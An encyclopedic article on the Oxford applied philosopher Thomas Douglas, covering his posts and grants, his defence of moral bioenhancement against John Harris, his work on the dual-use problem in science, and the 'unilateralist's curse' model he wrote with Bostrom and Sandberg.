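# Thomas Douglas: career and work in applied philosophy

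## Training, posts, grants and collaborators

Thomas (Tom) Douglas has been Professor of Applied Philosophy at the University of Oxford since 2020. He qualified as a doctor in New Zealand before turning to philosophy. He works in practical ethics, the study of what to do in real cases in areas such as medicine, punishment and new technology. A typical question is whether a court may order a sex offender to take a drug that lowers sexual desire. Since 1 October 2026 he has also been Interim Director of the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which does research in practical ethics. Apart from his college fellowships, he has spent his whole career since his doctorate at the institute or the centre it replaced.

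### Education and early work

Douglas started medicine at the University of Otago in 1997 and finished the MBChB, the New Zealand medical degree, in 2003. He also took a BMedSc in bioethics there in 2001 and 2002.

His first policy work dates from the same years. In 2002 he contributed to *New Technology Assessment in New Zealand*, a discussion document that the country's National Health Committee published in Wellington. In February 2006, by then living in Oxford, he prepared another for New Zealand's National Ethics Advisory Committee, about who should be responsible for addressing the legal issues that health research raises.

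Douglas went to Balliol College in 2003 on a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for students from abroad to study at Oxford. He studied Philosophy, Politics and Economics and received his BA in 2005. He stayed for a DPhil, Oxford's doctorate, which he completed in 2010. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, supported him for the first three years of the DPhil, and from 2007 he was also a Senior Scholar at Christ Church. His thesis was on the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Thomas Douglas*, a short biography from his first years as a research fellow. He published his paper "Moral Enhancement" in 2008, during the doctorate.

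Between November 2007 and the end of 2020, he also wrote roughly forty posts for *Practical Ethics*, the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, on subjects including lie detection by brain scan, bank bailouts and the funding of homoeopathy. He later returned to several of his blog subjects in his academic work. He wrote about compulsory chemical castration in October 2008, five years before he had a grant to study it. A May 2015 post on whether to punish crimes from the distant past preceded a 2019 article on the question in *Law and Philosophy*, and a post on ad blocking from later in 2015 preceded a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*.

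### The Uehiro Centre and the Uehiro Oxford Institute

The Centre is named after the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese nonprofit founded in 1987. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024), the Foundation had supported the Centre since 2003. Its support for Oxford more generally goes back to 1999. The Centre was part of the Faculty of Philosophy. Julian Savulescu, its founding chair, later left to run a bioethics centre at the National University of Singapore, and the moral philosopher Roger Crisp, a member from the start, became director.

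Douglas joined as a research fellow in 2010. In the Oxford system a researcher can hold a university post and a college fellowship at the same time, and he has had both throughout:

| Years | University post | College fellowship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010–13 | Wellcome Trust Research Fellow | Junior Research Fellow, Balliol |
| 2013–16 | Senior Research Fellow | William Golding Junior Fellow, Brasenose |
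| 2016–18 | Senior Research Fellow; also Director of Research from 2017 | Junior Research Fellow, Mansfield |
| 2018–20 | Senior Research Fellow and Director of Research | Hugh Price Fellow, Jesus |
| 2020 onwards | Professor of Applied Philosophy and Director of Research | Senior Research Fellow, Jesus |

On 1 October 2024 the Uehiro Oxford Institute replaced the Centre, and a large new gift from the Foundation supported it. The Institute is in the university's Humanities Division and no longer in the Faculty of Philosophy, but it keeps close links with the faculty. Its brief is wider than the Centre's, with more work with psychologists, psychiatrists and lawyers, more attention to policy and the public, and a consultancy service for groups facing ethical problems. Crisp was the founding director.

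Douglas became interim director when Crisp's term ended in the autumn of 2026. The University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute* presents the appointment as providing continuity while the Humanities Division looks for a permanent director. Applications for the permanent post had closed on 2 September, a month before he started.

At the Institute he leads a research programme on the ethics of predicting and influencing behaviour, which has included most of his funded work. He and his colleague Jonathan Pugh also run a scholarship scheme that brings young researchers from Japan to Oxford. *Tom Douglas*, an older University of Oxford staff profile, also lists teaching on the MSt in Practical Ethics, a part-time master's degree, and supervising graduate theses.

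### Grants

Douglas has had a leading role in four large projects since 2013. He was principal investigator of the first, "Neurointerventions in Crime Prevention: An Ethical Analysis", which the Wellcome Trust funded from 2013 to 2019 through an Investigator Award. Neurointerventions, such as drugs that reduce sexual desire or aggression, act directly on the brain, and the project was about when the state may offer them to offenders or impose them. The grant funded a research group, and several of his current co-authors first published with him in those years.

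From 2015 to 2019 he was also Lead Researcher on the Oxford Martin Programme on Collective Responsibility for Infectious Disease. The Oxford Martin School, a part of the university that supports research across disciplines on large practical problems, funded the programme. Douglas used infection control to think about criminal justice, and vice versa. In both, the state restrains people, or treats them without their consent, largely to protect others. He and Pugh compared the justifications in a 2016 article on medical intervention without consent. In 2019 he asked whether preventive detention, which means locking people up for what they might do, is morally worse than quarantine. A 2020 paper applied lessons from criminal justice to infection control.

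This work became relevant during the Covid-19 pandemic. In July 2020, Douglas and three colleagues sent evidence on compulsory vaccination and human rights law to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In 2021 he published "An In-Principle Case for Mandatory Vaccination" and argued in *The Brussels Times* that vaccine passports face no fundamental ethical objection. That year he and his co-authors made further submissions, on vaccine certificates and on making vaccination a condition of work in health and social care.

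His largest grant as sole principal investigator, among those with published sums, was a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research. He won the grant, which is for mid-career researchers, in the Council's 2018 call for "Protecting Minds: The Right to Mental Integrity and the Ethics of Arational Influence". The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database (*Protecting Minds*), lists Oxford's share as €1,910,264, which covered the university's whole cost. The project began in 2020 and ended in 2025 according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, though some listings give 2024. The project was about whether people have a moral right against certain kinds of interference with their minds. Its main product is a book, *Protecting Minds: The Right Against Mental Interference*, which Oxford University Press published online in January 2026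 and in hardback that February. The same grant paid for the book to be free to read.

The fourth project, the Oxford Martin Programme on Decarceration, began in October 2025 and will run until September 2028. It looks for safer and fairer alternatives to prison. The Oxford Martin School chose it and three other programmes from more than 60 proposals. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) gives the award as £991,466.65.

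Accounts of Douglas's role in the programme differ slightly. The annual report lists the psychiatrist Seena Fazel as principal investigator and Douglas as co-investigator. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Decarceration* describes Douglas as leading the programme, with Fazel and Rachel Condry as co-directors. These descriptions are compatible, since a grant can have one formal holder and several directors, but the programme is not Douglas's alone. The Institute is responsible for the work on ethics and human rights. One of its researchers, Kartik Upadhyaya, is studying whether some governments lack the moral standing to punish certain offenders, and whether that is a reason to release them.

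Douglas has a smaller part in two other awards. Charlotte Unruh at Southampton leads a £249,633 project on technology and meaningful work, funded by the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council. He is also co-investigator on a Danish project, led by Sune Holm in Copenhagen, about an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of major depression.

### Journals

Douglas became an associate editor of the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2011 and was an editor there from 2016 to 2018. He joined the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Journal of Practical Ethics* as an associate editor in 2012, the year before its first issue, and became its editor-in-chief in 2018.

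The second journal is free to read and funded by the Uehiro Foundation. For years it took papers by invitation only and offered a fee to authors and reviewers. The aim was to bring good moral and political philosophy to people who are not philosophers. One of the first issues after Douglas took charge focused mainly on Larry Temkin's doubts about aid to the world's poor, with replies from several philosophers, including William MacAskill. The journal moved to the University of Michigan's publishing service in January 2021 and was still publishing new articles in October 2025.

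Douglas probably still edited the journal when the Uehiro Centre became the Institute, but there is little evidence about whether he still does in late 2026. His profile at Jesus College, Oxford, lists him as an editor but uses the Centre's old name, and the Institute's newer profile of him doesn't mention the journal.

### Co-authors

Douglas often writes alone, as he did for the 2008 paper and the 2026 book, but much of his work since 2013 is co-authored. Most of his regular co-authors have been colleagues at the Centre.

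Savulescu is the earliest of these collaborators. He and Douglas sent a submission on the forensic use of bioinformation, such as DNA and fingerprints, to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in January 2007, when Douglas was in the second year of his doctorate. In 2010 they published a paper on synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge. They also wrote a chapter with the philosopher Ingmar Persson, *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*. It starts from the point that much illness comes from how people live, and that human behaviour also causes problems as large as climate change and terrorism. Savulescu and Douglas kept working together after Savulescu moved to Singapore, and in 2025 they and Lisa Forsberg published an article in *Philosophical Quarterly* on whether consent matters less for psychological interventions than for bodily ones.

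Forsberg has worked with Douglas mainly on questions that involve both ethics and law. In their first joint article, in 2016, they asked whether giving sex offenders drugs to lower their sexual desire counts as medical treatment or as part of the penal system. In later articles, they discussed what criminal rehabilitation is and what could justify a legal right to mental integrity. She was also a co-author of the Covid submissions, as were Isra Black and, on some of them, Pugh.

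Pugh's other work with Douglas includes several short papers on methadone, the substitute drug for people addicted to heroin and other opioids. With D. D'Hotman, they considered when the authorities may pressure someone into methadone treatment, and they argued against the US prison practice of forcing inmates to come off it. David Birks edited *Treatment for Crime* (2018) with Douglas, a collection of philosophical essays on neurointerventions in criminal justice. The year before, they had published a more abstract paper on the different ways of frustrating a desire.

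Gabriel De Marco's work with Douglas spans the Wellcome and European projects. They have replied to the objection that treating offenders' brains without consent sends a demeaning message. They have also written about nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. In their 2023 paper, they argue that a nudge can be resistible even if it is not transparent. In a paper with Forsberg and J. Simons, they tried to explain what makes a medical intervention "invasive", a word doctors often use. After that paper drew commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, the four published a reply.

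More recently, Douglas has written two papers on persuasion with T. Mitchell. The first, in 2024, was about cases where it is wrong to persuade people online even by rational means, and the second, in 2026, was about how to tell persuasion from manipulation. His main paper with Katrien Devolder, from 2022, is about whether gene editing benefits the person who grows from the edited embryo. He and Devolder also wrote a piece on the dangers of asbestos for the Belgian magazine *Knack*.

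Since about 2019 Douglas has published regularly with a group of scholars in law and psychiatry outside the Centre, chiefly Sjors Ligthart and Gerben Meynen, on what European human rights law implies for brain-reading and for brain devices in the rehabilitation of offenders. His work with Fazel, who is also outside the Centre, began before the decarceration programme. In 2017 they and others published an article calling for better data on the tools that courts and psychiatrists use to estimate whether someone will reoffend, and in 2021 they made the same request to a parliamentary committee.

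"The Unilateralist's Curse" is an exception. Douglas wrote it with Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who worked at a different Oxford group, the Future of Humanity Institute.

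## Moral enhancement and the dispute with John Harris

Biomedical enhancement means using drugs, genetic changes or other medical technology to improve normal human capacities rather than to treat disease. Some musicians take beta-blockers to steady their nerves before a performance, and some students take Ritalin to do better in exams. Much of the opposition to such enhancement concerns its effects on other people. Critics say that a person who makes herself cleverer may beat everyone else to the best jobs. In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Douglas looked for a kind of enhancement to which this criticism would not apply, and settled on one that improves a person's motives.

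### The 2008 argument

Douglas argued against what he called the Bioconservative Thesis, the view that it would be morally wrong for people to engage in biomedical enhancement even if it were possible and legal. He limited the thesis to people alive now or in roughly the next hundred years, and to technology that might plausibly exist by then. Since the thesis covers every kind of enhancement, one permissible case is enough to refute it.

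Douglas defined a motive as a psychological state or process that will cause a person to act unless other motives oppose it. On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to give her "morally better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had". One motive can therefore get worse if the rest improve enough. The change need not succeed, and it can come from self-education as well as pills. Douglas did not claim that the enhanced person would have a better character or always act better.

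Douglas argued that, on any plausible moral theory, better motives tend to benefit other people. He allowed for exceptions, since a kind act can misfire and someone with a stronger sense of justice may be more willing to punish. But he thought nobody could complain that moral enhancement regularly harms others for no moral purpose. *Moral Enhancement and Those Left Behind* (2016) argues in reply that widespread moral enhancement would raise the standards for praise and blame, making it harder for unenhanced people to do anything praiseworthy or to avoid blame.

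Philosophers also disagree about which motives are good. Some think it best to act on correct moral reasoning, and others put more weight on feelings such as sympathy. The answer varies with the person and the role, because a judge needs different motives from a parent. Douglas avoided this problem with the idea of a counter-moral emotion, one that interferes with every plausible candidate for a good motive. Aversion to a racial group can both bias someone trying to weigh people's claims fairly and limit her sympathy for members of that group. An impulse to violent aggression can likewise impair both reasoning and sympathy. He accepted that aggression is sometimes the right response, for example when one sees a stranger under attack, so he claimed only that weakening some emotions would, in some circumstances, be a moral enhancement.

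He then described a man called Smith and made five assumptions about him:

1. By taking a pill, or through some other biomedical intervention, Smith can expect to have better motives than he would otherwise have had.
2. Without it, he can expect to have some motives that are bad, and not merely less good than they could be.
3. The intervention works by weakening one or more of his emotions.
4. It has no side effects. It changes only what has to change for his motives to improve, and any other effects follow from that.
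5. Smith chooses freely, and if he goes ahead he does so for the best possible reasons.

Smith has some moral reason to take the pill, just as he would have a reason to work on his temper through reflection. Most of the paper is about whether anything outweighs that reason. The political philosopher Michael Sandel had objected that enhancement shows too little acceptance of what we are given. Douglas replied that a person should not accept bad motives in himself. He also could not find a sense of "unnatural" that made the pill both unnatural and wrong. If "unnatural" means artificial, for example, it applies to everything we do on purpose, including educating ourselves.

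Douglas gave more attention to the worry that good people invite others to exploit them. Suppose two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree to limit their catch. Neither can see what the other catches, but each knows the other's motives, and Jim is purely self-interested. If Jack is sure to overfish, Jim does better by keeping to the limit (a payoff of 5 rather than 1). If Jack has good motives and is sure to keep his word, Jim does better by cheating (11 rather than 10). With slightly different payoffs the result reverses, and one partner's good motives give the other a reason to cooperate. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a partner's good motives make no difference, because a self-interested player cheats anyway. Douglas concluded that a net increase in cheating was unlikely, though he did not estimate how often each kind of situation occurs.

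Douglas's argument, if it works, shows only that some people could permissibly improve their own motives by biomedical means. He said it doesn't follow that anyone should develop the technology or that the law should allow it, since others might use the same techniques to make people more selfish. He later wrote that the argument probably had little practical importance because few people would want the treatment.

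### Persson and Savulescu's stronger claim

In the same 2008 special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the much more ambitious argument that moral enhancement should be compulsory if a safe and effective form ever became available. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) dates the debate from these two papers.

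Persson and Savulescu restated their argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, but technology now lets a growing number of people do enormous damage. It is also easier to harm than to help. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly any will ever be in a position to save as many. The worst case is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They doubt that education alone can improve people fast enough to prevent it, so they also want research into biological methods, though they admit these may come too late.

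Douglas only has to show that it would be permissible for one person to take a moral enhancement pill. Persson and Savulescu think it is urgent to find a treatment, and their argument requires one that works on most of humanity. An objection can therefore defeat their argument without defeating his.

### Harris's objections

John Harris, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, had long been one of the most enthusiastic supporters of enhancement, so his opposition was a surprise. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) objected to changing emotions directly, without improving reasoning or beliefs. He did not object to drugs that make people less prejudiced by helping them think better.

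In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011), Douglas answered Harris with a case he called the Biased Judge. James, a district court judge, grew up in a racist environment and knows that the emotional responses he acquired there still influence him. He is more inclined to steer jurors towards a guilty verdict, or to recommend a harsh sentence, when the defendant is African-American. A drug would reduce this bias, and it is hard to see why James should refuse it.

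Douglas also pointed out that people already manage their emotions without correcting any beliefs. A man who keeps cheating on his partners may avoid the places where he is tempted, or tell his friends that he has given up a certain bar so that he would be embarrassed if they saw him there. This seems permissible, and even admirable if he has tried everything else. If Harris accepts such cases, he can conclude only that direct changes to emotion are sometimes wrong; otherwise, he has to explain why common sense is mistaken. The comparison is a little loose, because the man changes his surroundings but not his desires, whereas a drug would change him. But it shows that improving one's reasoning is not the only respectable way to behave better.

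Harris doubted that direct methods would reduce racial aversion, which he thought unlikely to be a gut reaction like a fear of spiders. He argued that it usually rests on false beliefs and careless generalisation, for which the obvious cure is education and better reasoning. He added that education, legislation and public disapproval had already reduced racism dramatically in a century without biological intervention. Douglas replied that a treatment can work without addressing the cause of a condition, as painkillers do. He cited psychological studies in which automatic racial bias did not correlate with belief in racial stereotypes. He also noted that therapists can reduce a fear of spiders by gradual exposure, whatever the patient believes about how poisonous they are. This is a good answer to the claim that direct methods can't work, though education might still work better.

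Harris argued that moral enhancement could take away our freedom. He quoted *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". For Harris, freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. Education and law give a person reasons to behave well, but she can still reject them. An intervention that made wrongdoing impossible would remove that choice, and virtue along with it, since nobody deserves credit for doing what she has to do.

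Douglas accepted that some interventions would reduce a person's freedom to be immoral, as a drug that planted an overwhelming desire to give to charity might. But James's drug removes an influence that James himself rejects, and he can still choose to be unjust afterwards. Douglas thought such a change was better described as making James freer. He also said that some losses of freedom are worth it, as when a bystander stops a murder. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) adds that an intervention which only blocked a person's actions might not be a moral enhancement in Douglas's sense, because the bad motives could remain.

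Harris argued that moral enhancement could make people worse, because morality needs the same dispositions that lead to wickedness. Strong aversion to a race is ugly, but something would be wrong with a person who felt no aversion to whoever had tortured her family. Harris doubted that any drug could weaken the first kind of aversion without weakening the second.

Douglas conceded that the emotions would need fine-tuning, since strong sympathy for victims is a fault in a judge at a criminal trial but a virtue in someone deciding what to give to charity. He also conceded that the available tools are imprecise, but replied that many medical treatments are too, and doctors use them cautiously instead of giving them up.

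Douglas then strengthened Harris's objection. People might use the techniques recklessly, or in the service of false moral beliefs. Heinrich Himmler, for example, would have regarded the suppression of sympathy for Jews as a moral improvement. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado hoped that electrical stimulation of the brain would produce a less cruel human being, and within months other scientists were defending its use to put down civil rights riots. Douglas admitted that someone might develop this into an argument that attempts at direct moral enhancement will *typically* make people worse, which could justify discouraging or even banning them. Harris had not made that argument, and Douglas thought it would probably require a detailed historical study that nobody had done. That is a fair reply to Harris, but a government considering such treatments would presumably want the study first.

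### Evidence from common drugs

Some evidence comes from drugs that people already take for other reasons. *Are You Morally Modified?* (Levy, Douglas and colleagues, 2014) reviewed three examples, including propranolol, a beta-blocker that doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and other conditions. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, a single 40 mg dose reduced automatic racial bias on a standard test, compared with a placebo. This supports Douglas's view, against Harris, that direct methods can work, although it was only one study of one dose.

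The other two examples are more awkward for him. Citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin activity, led people to divide money more fairly in one experiment. But lowering serotonin made people more likely to reject unfair offers, so Levy and colleagues suggested that antidepressants like citalopram might make users easier to exploit. The hormone oxytocin increased trust, but it also made participants more reluctant to sacrifice a person of their own race, though not of another race, in a moral dilemma. The contraceptive pill, which more than 100 million women take, may raise oxytocin levels.

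Most of these effects were small, but they could add up across millions of users. Whether a given drug makes behaviour better or worse depends on the person and the situation, much as Harris had warned. In *Disease, Normality and Current Pharmacological Moral Modification*, a reply to commentators, Levy, Douglas and colleagues accepted that results from healthy volunteers may not carry over to patients. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015) includes the same caution and reports that one dose of citalopram nearly doubled what people would pay to avoid harming others.

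### Where the dispute stands

Douglas and Harris disagree mainly about whether changing an emotion without improving anyone's reasoning can count as moral improvement and leave the person free. Harris thinks that acting morally means being able to defend what one does, and a person whose kindness comes from a drug may have no defence except that she felt like it. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, found that the two sides had argued this point without resolving it. They think the contrast between moral and cognitive abilities is overdrawn, because the two depend so much on each other.

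Douglas's position looks strongest where someone has already reasoned correctly and an emotion interferes, as with James. It is weaker where the drug supplies a new motive, or where somebody else decides who needs improving. Douglas addressed a version of that last problem in his later work on offenders.

In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* (2024), the sedative lorazepam affected what people chose in moral dilemmas but not what they judged permissible. The two experiments had only 41 and 31 participants. If the result holds up, drugs can affect motivation without working through moral judgement, which Douglas's argument requires and Harris dislikes.

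Harris's argument with Persson and Savulescu continued separately. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defended the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. They argued that it would leave people with plenty of freedom and that preventing harm to victims justified the loss of freedom it did cause. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) questioned whether anything could be a moral enhancement if it denied people the chance to choose to be good.

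After reviewing 85 publications, Specker and colleagues judged the debate too speculative and asked for more work on realistic treatments for specific groups. Some later work looks at existing substances. In *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025), Streicher, Register and colleagues, including Savulescu, set out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments about psychedelic drugs.

### Enhanced beings and moral status

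Douglas's defence of improving people's motives doesn't extend to improving intelligence and other mental abilities, and he has considered an extreme form of the harm that these improvements might do. A being's moral status is, roughly, how much its interests count for its own sake. Most people think that all ordinary adults have the same moral status, which is higher than that of other animals. If enhancement produced "post-persons" with even higher status, it might become permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for them, perhaps in lethal medical experiments.

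The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that a higher level of moral status is possible. In *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2011), he treats moral status as a threshold, so that every being that can be accountable for reasons has full status and greater ability adds nothing. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), Douglas argues that Buchanan's response to the worry fails. He responds instead that even if ordinary humans might lose some of their immunity to permissible harm, the overall distribution of that immunity across all beings need not get worse.

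Agar (2012) agreed in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that post-persons are possible, but concluded that we should avoid creating them. Part of his case was that the arrival of humans had been bad for other animals, such as rhesus monkeys. Douglas (2012) replied in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* that humans often mistreat monkeys, while Agar was assuming that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways. He also asked readers to imagine a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that has only animals. The animals would be worse off, but Douglas argued that adding people wouldn't obviously be wrong, because many of those people would have rich lives. This second argument depends on the premise that the value of new lives can outweigh harm to those who already exist, which many philosophers reject.

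In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) made a partial concession to critics of enhancement. He argued that they have a better case when they appeal to harm than when they give their usual reasons, but that even this case is not obviously decisive.

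## Misusable knowledge and the paper with Bostrom and Sandberg

When Douglas answered Harris, he admitted that people might misuse techniques for changing emotions. The same worry applies to a lot of science, and Douglas had been working on it since at least 2009. The dual-use problem, as he calls it, is whether to create or spread knowledge that could do good but carries a serious risk of misuse. The classic example is nuclear physics before and during the Second World War. By the time Douglas took up the subject, most discussion was about biology. Scientists had accidentally made a vaccine-resistant mousepox virus, and others had built poliovirus from scratch.

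### Early work on the dual-use problem

In 2009, while still a doctoral student, Douglas held a Wellcome Trust fellowship to research a UK Parliament briefing, *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009). It covers DNA synthesis, neuroscience and laser enrichment of uranium. It reports that the Nature Publishing Group had received 74,000 biology papers since 2005, and that editors had flagged 28 for a security review but had not rejected or changed any of them. This could mean that dangerous papers are rare, or that editors are bad at recognising them. The briefing adds that scientists may lack the expertise to judge security risks, partly because the relevant information about terrorist groups may be secret.

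Douglas also appeared on *The Flipside of Scientific Freedom*, a University of Oxford podcast released that August. He said that scientists and bioethicists had thought a good deal about whether researchers produce knowledge in ethical ways, but much less about whether it is right to produce knowledge that others could misuse. Two of the other guests doubted that restrictions would help. The MP Phil Willis opposed any censorship of science and said most of the relevant material was already on the internet. Charles Penn, a microbiologist and journal editor, could imagine holding a paper back in rare cases, but pointed out that researchers discuss results with colleagues long before they publish.

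Douglas later reused an example from his 2010 paper with Savulescu on synthetic biology. In the example, it is 2030, and doctors treat some cancers with designer viruses, which are expensive to make. You discover a cheap way to make them on out-of-date machines that are now everywhere, and you have to decide whether to publish it. Poor countries could finally afford the treatments, but a single terrorist group with one of these machines could make enough vaccine-resistant smallpox to devastate humanity.

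In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, a chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Douglas asked how far arithmetic could help with such cases. Suppose a scientist is considering research on how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The work has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. The expected gain is 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 5,000, so she should not pursue the project.

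The answer is very sensitive to the second probability. If the chance of an attack were 2%, the project would come out ahead, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate such a chance that precisely. Douglas discussed this problem along with five others:

- There may be no single scale on which to measure all the outcomes.
- People's estimates are biased.
- Careful calculation uses up time and money.
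- It may be reasonable to avoid a large risk even when the expected values are equal.
- It may matter that the scientist would only foresee the attack, while somebody else would intend it and carry it out.

Douglas did not say whether these objections succeed, but asked how much of the method would survive if they did. Expected value might be only a rough guide to what to do. If calculating it is too demanding or misleading, scientists could follow simpler rules and use expected value as the standard for choosing between them. If the last two objections are right, expected value isn't the correct standard either, though Douglas thought it could still be the default, so that departures from it need justification. This is a modest result, and he said it was a long way from the original procedure.

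### Scientific isolationism

Many scientists have thought they don't need to make any such assessment. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the first atomic bomb, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and only afterwards argue about what to do with it. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) called this view scientific isolationism. An isolationist thinks people may make decisions about science without morally appraising how others are likely to use the results. This is different from thinking that the state should leave scientists alone, since a scientist who is legally free to publish still has to decide whether she should.

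Douglas started by comparing scientific knowledge with other tools. Most people think an arms manufacturer should consider what its customers will do with the weapons, and a company selling cleaning chemicals should consider whether buyers will make illegal drugs with them. Scientific knowledge also has good and bad uses, so isolationists need to explain why it is different.

One explanation is that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. Douglas replied that its uses could still matter. If the value of knowledge always came first, governments should spend vastly more on science and pay for hospitals and schools only to the extent that they helped science. Another explanation is that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. But a government deciding whether to let companies sell weapons to rebels in a civil war can't predict much either, and few people would say that it may therefore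 ignore how the rebels might use them.

He then considered a weaker view, on which only individual researchers and research groups may ignore the uses of their work. Its defenders might say that one scientist's restraint is pointless because someone else will soon make the same discovery. Douglas's main counterexample was research on H5N1 bird flu. After two groups had made the virus transmissible by air between ferrets, scientists in the field agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year, though any of them could have broken it. Douglas took this as some evidence that individuals can affect the pace of science. I think it shows a little less than that, because each scientist's restraint made a difference only if the others held back too.

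He also replied that even short delays might add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. He added that a scientist may have reason not to join a group that collectively does wrong, even if her own contribution is tiny, much as people have reason to limit their carbon emissions.

Douglas thought the best defence of the weaker view appealed to a division of moral labour. A lawyer argues for her client and leaves it to the legal system to produce just verdicts. Scientists could likewise pursue knowledge and leave the assessment of misuse to regulators. Nobody would do the same work twice, the assessors would have the right expertise, and they could judge whole kinds of research at once.

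He found two limits to this defence. First, it works only if regulators do their share, and in 2014 they mostly didn't. Research ethics committees looked at how scientists did their work, and most funders ignored the risk of misuse. Second, even good regulators will miss things, so it would be better if scientists made at least a quick check whenever there was a clear and severe danger. Such cases are rare, so the checks would take little effort, and they might prevent a disaster. On this view, scientists may ignore the uses of their work most of the time. But the dual-use problem normally arises only when the danger is clear and severe, so the defence fails in the cases where scientists would want to use it.

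The second limit is more important because better regulation would not remove it. But a difficulty remains even if every scientist in a field makes the check honestly, because they may disagree. If each acts on her own answer, the most optimistic one will publish, whatever the others decided.

### How the co-authorship came about

Douglas, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg wrote about this difficulty in general terms. Bostrom, a philosopher, had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and Sandberg was a researcher there.

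Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that FHI and the Uehiro Centre shared offices in Littlegate House for FHI's first years. The two groups were also the Oxford partners in ENHANCE, a project on human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. Douglas was writing his thesis on enhancement at the time, but it isn't clear whether he worked on the project. Sandberg also wrote with Savulescu and others at the Centre about drugs that might affect love, so a paper by members of both groups was not unusual.

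*The Unilateralist's Curse* first appeared as a 2013 working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas. The Oxford Martin School's page for it lists all three under FHI, although Douglas's fellowship was at the Uehiro Centre. *Social Epistemology* received a version in November 2014 and published it online in January 2016, with Douglas now as second author.

It isn't known who proposed the paper or who wrote which parts. During his Wellcome fellowship, Douglas was working on "the ethics of creating dangerous knowledge", according to *Thomas Douglas*. He may well have supplied the dual-use material, since the paper opens with a dual-use problem and cites the same mousepox and poliovirus studies as his parliamentary briefing. But Bostrom had published a paper in 2011 on information that does harm when it spreads, so the subject could have come from either of them.

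The paper's funding line lists the Oxford Martin School and a Wellcome Trust grant, WT087211, without specifying which author the grant supported. It was probably Douglas, since he was the author with a Wellcome fellowship, and Bostrom and Sandberg both had posts in an Oxford Martin programme.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, opens with an example in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

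The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful initiative to go ahead too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can start it alone. This can happen even if none of them is reckless or biased. Some agents will overestimate the initiative's value and others will underestimate it, but it goes ahead if the most optimistic agent thinks it worthwhile. The more agents there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the true value. Economists call a similar problem the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

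In the model, an initiative has a true value V\*, which is negative if it would do harm. Each of N agents sees this value plus a random error of her own, and goes ahead if the result is positive. F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x. An agent correctly holds back from a harmful initiative if her error is no greater than −V\*, which has probability F(−V\*). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V\*)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

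P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

Suppose that the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single agent then wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 50% with four agents, 58% with five, and about 97% with twenty.

The model assumes that errors are independent. Colleagues who read the same papers and trust the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more such colleagues increases the danger by less than the formula implies.

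The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one agent can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council veto, although they accept that some vetoes simply reflect national interests.

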